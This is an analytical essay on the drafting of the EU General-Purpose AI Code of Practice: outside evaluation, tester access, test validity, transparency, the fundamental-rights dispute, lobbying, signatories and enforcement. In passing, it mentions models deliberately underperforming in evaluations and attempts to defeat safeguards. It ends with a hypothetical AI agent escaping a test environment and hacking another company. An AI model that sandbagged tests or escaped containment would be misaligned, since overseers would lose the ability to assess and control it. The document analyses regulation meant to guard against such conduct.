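The drafters responded by limiting the duty to two cases. They also pointed out that the AI Office would receive assessors' findings only at release, as part of the company's report, and that the company could disagree with them. This largely answers the fear of a licensing regime, but it also means that a company could release a model despite an outsider's alarming findings, as long as it recorded its disagreement.

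Wider access for outside testers also raised security concerns. The second draft would have given them "secure and non-restrictive access" to released models, whereas companies were used to admitting a few selected assessors under strict confidentiality. The concerns have some force, since both Reuel and Anderljung had warned in their own papers that wider access can make theft easier. The final text requires "adequate" access and lets companies vary their security measures with the version of the model.

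The next version strengthened the duty again. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to excuse themselves from outside assessment, but thought the safeguards as a whole were considerably weaker than in the first draft. In the last round of drafting, the think tank interface asked for outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search had found no qualified assessor. It argued that a firm rule would give new testing organisations the certainty they needed to enter the market.

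The final text comes close to interface's proposal. It makes outside evaluation the default and gives a public call open for 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example of an adequate search for evaluators. The drafters did not necessarily take that figure from interface, and they kept a second exemption that interface had wanted to omit.

The rule also moved from the governance section to an appendix on model evaluations. In the first draft, independent experts might have reviewed the company's framework and safety reports as well as its models, but Appendix 3.5 requires them only to evaluate models. The move fits the goal of a simpler structure, which Oliver and colleagues had made a priority in the third draft. One clear benefit is that outside evaluations now have to meet the same scientific standards as the company's own.

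### When a company may do without outsiders

A signatory can skip outside evaluation of a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Suppose a signatory wants to sell a smaller, cheaper version of a model that it fully assessed last year. To skip the evaluation, it must not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise. The new model must score no higher than the old one on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The signatory also must not know of anything else, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially raise the risk.

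This exception will rarely help a company at the frontier, whose next model is normally more capable than its last. But it has two weaknesses. A model released before the Code appeared can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, if the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The exception also depends on benchmarks. Most of those in Reuel's study came with no measure of uncertainty, and without one it is hard to tell which differences are negligible. The Code partly deals with this by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks and a wide safety margin for measurement error.

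The other exception covers a company that looks for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. It must start looking early and promptly notify any evaluator it identifies. If the search still fails, the company must take the missing evidence into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Measure 7.4 also requires it to justify the omission in its Model Report.

The weak point of this exception is that the company runs the search for testers and sets the terms, and unattractive terms will keep applicants away. The AI Office can question a half-hearted search, but the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, a year after the duties began to apply. Requiring the company to publish its terms would have made such a search easier to expose. Still, removing the exception altogether could have let a shortage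 of testers block a release, which is close to what providers feared.

### Who tests, with what and for how long

A qualified evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk concerned and experience testing models, follow suitable security procedures, and agree to protect any trade secrets it needs to see. It must also have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. The definition does not specify when a fee from the company amounts to financial dependence, which matters because a small testing firm may have only a handful of possible clients.

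Under Appendix 3.4, which applies to internal and outside teams alike, evaluators receive:

- adequate access to the model, including where appropriate its internal workings, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards;
- information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results;
- enough computing power, staff and engineering support to run tests at length and repeat them;
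- enough time, for which the Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable example for most risks and methods.

The company may not store or analyse outside evaluators' inputs and outputs without their express permission.

Most of the ASPIRE criteria have a counterpart in the Code. Measure 3.2, for example, requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which is close to a "searching attitude". The Code matches the criteria least closely on independence and time. The company still chooses the evaluator and decides what access is adequate, although Measure 7.4 requires it to explain its choice of evaluator. The Code's example of twenty business days is less than a sixth of the six months that Anderljung and his co-authors had recommended. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Code's is for an evaluation and theirs is for the whole period of scrutiny. But a company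 could follow the Code's example and release a model far sooner than they recommended.

Under Measure 7.4, outside evaluators' reports go into the Model Report only as far as existing confidentiality duties allow, and the evaluators still decide whether to publish their findings. Including a report does not mean the company endorses it. The reports give the AI Office a second account of the model to compare with the company's own.

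### Access after release

Appendix 3.5 concerns evaluators whom the company appoints for its formal risk assessment. Measure 3.5 extends access to a wider group once the model is on the market. A signatory must publish criteria for applicants and give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, to that model's written reasoning where it exists, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Similarly safe models are also exempt from this measure.

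The company may use the evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and it may not train on their test material without permission. It also promises not to retaliate against testers by legal or technical means, such as cutting off their accounts. The promise holds as long as the tester follows the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws and does not intentionally disrupt the service, unlawfully use confidential user data, endanger public safety or use findings as a threat. The procedure may not normally delay publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, but a longer delay is possible in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially increase the risk.

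The limit of thirty business days, or about six weeks, is shorter than the 60 days in the second draft. The drafters had reported few objections to this part of the first draft, which may explain why it was kept while the rules on testing before release changed repeatedly. The safe harbour resembles the one in the ASPIRE paper, but the idea predates that paper. Anderljung and colleagues cite congressional testimony by their co-author Rumman Chowdhury on the need to protect good-faith testers.

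### How good the tests must be

Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These are ordinary terms from research methodology, and the glossary of the final text, which the European Commission published, gives examples of how to demonstrate each. Reuel's papers cover much of the same ground:

| Standard in the Code | Examples of how to show it | Closest point in Reuel's work |
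|---|---|---|
| Internal validity: the result is accurate within the test setting | Large samples, statistical significance, repeated runs, keeping test data out of training | Benchmark criteria on statistical significance and on marking test data |
| External validity: the result is a fair guide to behaviour elsewhere | Varied test settings, and a record of how they differ from real use | An open problem, which the benchmark criteria do not score |
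| Reproducibility: others can obtain consistent results | Peer review, independent replication, or secure release of data and code to the AI Office | Benchmark criterion on scripts that replicate results |

The most specific overlap is that *BetterBench* and the Code's glossary both mention canary strings, unique markers that benchmark developers put in their files so that AI companies can filter those files out of training data. But *BetterBench* credits earlier benchmarks with the idea, so any specialist could have suggested it for the Code.

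BetterBench rewards developers who let anyone rerun a test, whereas a signatory to the Code of Practice can show reproducibility by giving its data and code to the AI Office alone. Limiting access this way is sensible for a test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, but it leaves the public dependent on the AI Office's competence.

External validity is the most demanding of the three standards, because researchers do not yet know how to guarantee it. The Code lets a company support its claim by documenting how the test differs from the real world, which is honest but may not settle whether the results apply there. Appendix 3.2 helps somewhat by requiring evaluators to draw out the model's abilities at least as skilfully as the relevant misusers could, give it the tools it is likely to have in practice, and minimise the risk that it deliberately underperforms. Under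 Appendix 3.3, they must also test whether safeguards withstand attempts to defeat them. These steps raise the lower bound that Reuel and her co-authors describe, but they cannot establish an upper bound.

### What the public sees

Most of this evidence goes to the AI Office. Measure 22 of the first draft would have had companies publish their frameworks and safety reports, except for parts that would substantially increase risk or reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to society. The drafters asked how burdensome publication would be, given that companies already published descriptions of their models and tests.

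Measure 10.2 of the final text requires less. A signatory must publish only summaries of its Framework and Model Reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. A Model Report summary includes a high-level description of the results and safeguards, but the company may remove sensitive commercial information. It does not have to publish a summary for a similarly safe model. Measure 10.2 also does not specifically require the summary to include outside evaluators' findings, so the public may have to rely on the evaluators to publish them.

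## What the vice-chairs said about the drafting, and what followed

The confidentiality declaration that binds the drafters until 2030 limits what Anderljung and Reuel can say about their part in the Code. The fullest public statements that carry their names are the opening statements to the three drafts, from all thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, and a statement of 10 July 2025 from the nine responsible for the Safety and Security Chapter. These show what the two were willing to endorse, but not who proposed a point or who gave way on it. Schaake also spoke in her own name, for instance on The AI Policy Podcast in September 2025 (*Unpacking the EU AI Act Code of Practice with Marietje Schaake*, 2025), but her remarks are evidence only of her own views.

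### The statements on the drafts

The opening statements are mostly about method. In the first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, the drafters set out six principles for the rest of the work. They wanted measures specific enough for a company to know how to comply, yet flexible enough to keep up with the technology. They suggested that one way to get both was to point companies to sources that change over time, such as incident databases, standards and AI Office guidance. They also wanted to avoid unnecessary proxy measures, which a company might satisfy without reducing the risk.

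The opening statement to the second draft warned participants not to read too much into the new text. Suggestions that had been added might later be removed, and a passage might be unchanged only because the drafters had not reached it yet. The European Commission published the second draft after 354 submissions on the first. The new draft added a seventh principle, that companies should get credit for achieving equal or better safety by less burdensome means. The recitals of the final chapter keep a version of this principle.

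By the third draft, the drafters had received another 336 submissions and dropped the performance indicators. Oliver and colleagues said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. This gave companies some freedom and meant the AI Office had more to read and judge.

Two FAQs and an Explainer accompanied the third draft on an unofficial website run by Alexander Zacherl, a vice-chair of Working Group 2. Zacherl (2025) says in *Code of Practice* that "the respective Chairs and Vice Chairs" wrote them to answer questions that many stakeholders had asked.

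### The dispute over fundamental rights

The third draft also caused the sharpest public argument of the process. Meyer (2025), in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, traced how the list of risks changed. The first draft treated large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk. The second no longer named disinformation but still covered large-scale manipulation that threatened fundamental rights or democratic values, such as election interference. The first two drafts both included large-scale discrimination. The third listed risks to democratic processes and to rights such as non-discrimination only "for potential consideration", and its official summary called them additional risks that providers might choose to assess.

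On 25 March 2025 a group of current and former lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, signed first. They called narrowing an agreed law through a code of practice "dangerous, undemocratic", and warned that a provider with extreme political positions could use its model to interfere in elections. Civil society organisations sent Virkkunen a separate letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), which also objected to the downgrading of risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

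The lawmakers and the drafters disagreed about the legal purpose of the Act's capability test. The lawmakers argued that the test determines which models the duties cover, and that the provider of a covered model must assess every kind of risk the definition mentions, including risks to fundamental rights. In their July 2025 statement, the drafters took a narrower view, though they were discussing how many companies the rules should cover, not replying to the letter. In their view, the core of the definition is that the risk itself must be specific to capabilities at or beyond the frontier. Biased hiring advice would then usually fall outside the duty, since much weaker models can give it too.

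The definition supports the drafters' reading because it explicitly ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. The lawmakers could point to recital 110 of the Act, whose description of systemic risks includes harmful bias, discrimination and disinformation. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but do not create duties by themselves. The drafters' reading was defensible, but the Act did not require it, and the people who had negotiated the text were entitled to be annoyed.

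Schaake gave a conciliatory reply, telling Meyer on 27 March that the letter was strong on the scope of the law and that the drafters looked forward to discussing it. The Commission said it would not take a position until it had the final draft.

The final text moved part of the way back. A signatory must always assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
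- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, which the Code recognises could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights.

Non-discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and abusive imagery appear in a wider list of risk types that a company must work through when it identifies its model's risks. The company then decides whether any of them has the essential characteristics of a systemic risk, the first of which is that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. The drafters conceded that considering these risks should no longer be optional, but they kept their reading of the law, so a company can still consider discrimination, conclude that it is not specific to frontier models and take it no further.

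Benifei accepted the result as a compromise. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that he said the lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reported that he and Michael McNamara, who co-chaired the Parliament's working group on AI, welcomed the Code as a first level of protection but worried about its implementation.

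### Who put pressure on the text

Critics also attributed the weaker passages to lobbying by American companies backed by the US government. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, argued this in its report *Coded for privileged access* of 30 April 2025. Campaigners cited the report that summer in 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). Benifei also saw pressure from Washington, and thought it naive to expect concessions to satisfy the Trump administration. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that tightening the rules on American technology companies would be a "terrible mistake". The Commission replied that it applied its rules equally to companies from every country.

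Companies and governments almost certainly pressed for changes, but it is much harder to show that their pressure produced any particular one. Between the first draft and the last, the publication duties shrank and whistleblower protection stopped being a separate commitment, and companies had reason to welcome both changes. But the requirement for outside evaluation became stricter again after the second draft, although providers had argued against a strict mandate. The drafters cited legal constraints, which could also explain some of the losses. Outsiders cannot easily separate the two explanations, because a company that wants a measure removed will naturally argue that it has no basis in the law.

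The most specific allegation concerns the last few weeks. After publication, five members of the European Parliament, including Benifei and McNamara, complained that the Commission had allowed last-minute changes that removed elements on public transparency and weakened provisions on assessing and mitigating risk. They wrote that the Parliament had not been consulted on the changes, while most providers had "reportedly" received the full final draft, a claim that relied on other people's accounts. If this is right, the companies had a chance to object to the final wording that legislators did not have, which is a serious fault in the process whatever effect it had on the text.

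European companies were pushing too. In early July the chief executives of leading European companies called for a two-year pause in implementing the Act, according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). A group of AI experts wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen urging her to resist the late attacks on the Code, as the Dutch organisation ALLAI described in its *Open Letter*.

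### Complaints of burden, and who signed

Providers thought the Code was still too demanding. In a press release that Andrews quoted, the technology trade association CCIA Europe said the Code remained overly prescriptive and went beyond the Act, though it acknowledged that the drafters had streamlined the safety and security measures. Kent Walker of Google said the Code risked slowing the development and deployment of AI in Europe. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said its "over-reach" would throttle both.

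The Commission replies that a voluntary code cannot impose obligations and only describes a way to meet those in the Act. This is legally correct but somewhat oversimplified, because a company that declines to sign must still satisfy the AI Office in some other way, knowing what the Code would have required. The charge that the Code exceeds the Act is strongest against the governance measures, which have the least basis in the Act.

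The drafters dealt with the burden on signatories partly by making exceptions. Small and medium-sized signatories may put less detail in their Model Reports and can ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. Any signatory can write one report for several models if the risk work on one can't be understood without the others. These exceptions do little for a company as large as Meta.

The AI Board and the Commission approved the Code in the days before the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, as Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* recorded. By then most of the leading American developers had accepted it.

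| Company | Position in summer 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Signed |
| Google | Committed to signing, with reservations |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Signed or announced that they intended to |
| Meta | Refused |

The entry for Microsoft and Amazon comes from *Navigating the AI Act*, by the law firm RPC. It also gives Meta's reasons for not signing, which were legal uncertainty for model developers and measures that go beyond the scope of the Act. Google's decision to sign suggests that not all the complaints about burden were reasons to stay out. Signatories got a simpler way to demonstrate compliance and a year of leniency, during which the AI Office would treat those that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith.

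### Six requests to the Commission

On the day the Code appeared, the nine drafters of the Safety and Security Chapter issued a statement telling the Commission what it still had to do. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the statement. The drafters called their own chapter the best framework of its kind in the world, but most of the statement is about how the system around the chapter could fail.

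They first asked for regular updates to the Code. They proposed a review on a fixed cycle, such as every two years, involving independent experts but less work than the original nine-month drafting. They wanted emergency updates that took effect at once to be possible only in very rare cases, and the AI Office to keep issuing guidance between reviews. The Commission has adopted the timetable. In its Q&A, last updated on 20 July 2026, it promises a review at least every two years and possibly a streamlined procedure, but includes no emergency route. It has also begun to give the kind of guidance the drafters wanted. In advice on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, it lists the passages of the Code that deal with autonomy and tool use.

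The request about **scope** mattered most to the design of the Code. The drafters had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, and said they had repeatedly told the AI Office so. They stated this assumption in the second draft and warned that, if it proved wrong, the Code might need significant changes, such as several tiers of commitments. In March 2025 they thought that information from the AI Office seemed to confirm it. Four months later they warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations might soon cover many more models than just the most advanced ones, with estimates of hundreds of models within a few years.

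They suggested setting a new threshold, giving companies a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, using criteria other than computing power, and limiting enforcement priorities to risks at the frontier. The threshold had not changed by late July 2026, when the Commission still described it as under review.

Even if there are hundreds of models above the threshold, a few large companies could build most of them. The governance duties would then still fall on the kind of company the drafters had in mind, but the AI Office would struggle to read all the reports. If many smaller companies also built models above the threshold, they would face rules on risk committees, audit and outside evaluation that the drafters had written with a few very large companies in mind.

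The drafters included whistleblowing only as an example in Measure 8.3, but they also asked for a whistleblower channel at the AI Office. They wanted it to allow anonymous communication and give people the same rights as the national channels, including response deadlines and clear rules on disclosing trade secrets. The AI Office met the central part of this request in November 2025, when it opened a confidential tool that accepts anonymous reports of suspected breaches of the Act.

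They backed a proposal from a group of AI experts for 100 people in the AI Safety unit and 200 in total to implement the Act. They cared as much about who was hired. Britain's AI Security Institute had recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching candidates directly, paying well above normal government rates and hiring quickly. The drafters pointed out that the institute had no regulation to enforce, which makes the comparison awkward for the Commission, since it does.

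The drafters asked for a **technical foresight unit** because of what they had seen while working with the AI Office. Its staff were excellent but few, and urgent deadlines took up all their time, so nobody was responsible for following developments at the frontier and working out what they meant for enforcement. Finally, the drafters asked for **more international engagement**. Model Reports would give the AI Office information about companies' risk management that no other authority had, and the drafters wanted it to use that information in its work with other governments while protecting trade secrets and security. These protections will limit how much it can share, since the most useful details in a Model Report are often the most sensitive.

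The Commission's Q&A is a guide for companies and does not cover staffing, foresight or international work, so it does not show whether the Commission has acted on those three requests.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The year of leniency ended on 2 August 2026. Since then the Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also request information, obtain access to a model and order a recall, as the Future of Life Institute sets out. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

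These powers would matter if, for example, a signatory's AI agent got out of a test environment and hacked another company's systems. Such an incident would involve two of the Code's four specified risks, loss of control and cyberattacks. If it were a serious cybersecurity breach, the signatory would have to report it under Commitment 9, even before releasing the model, because that commitment covers the model's whole life.
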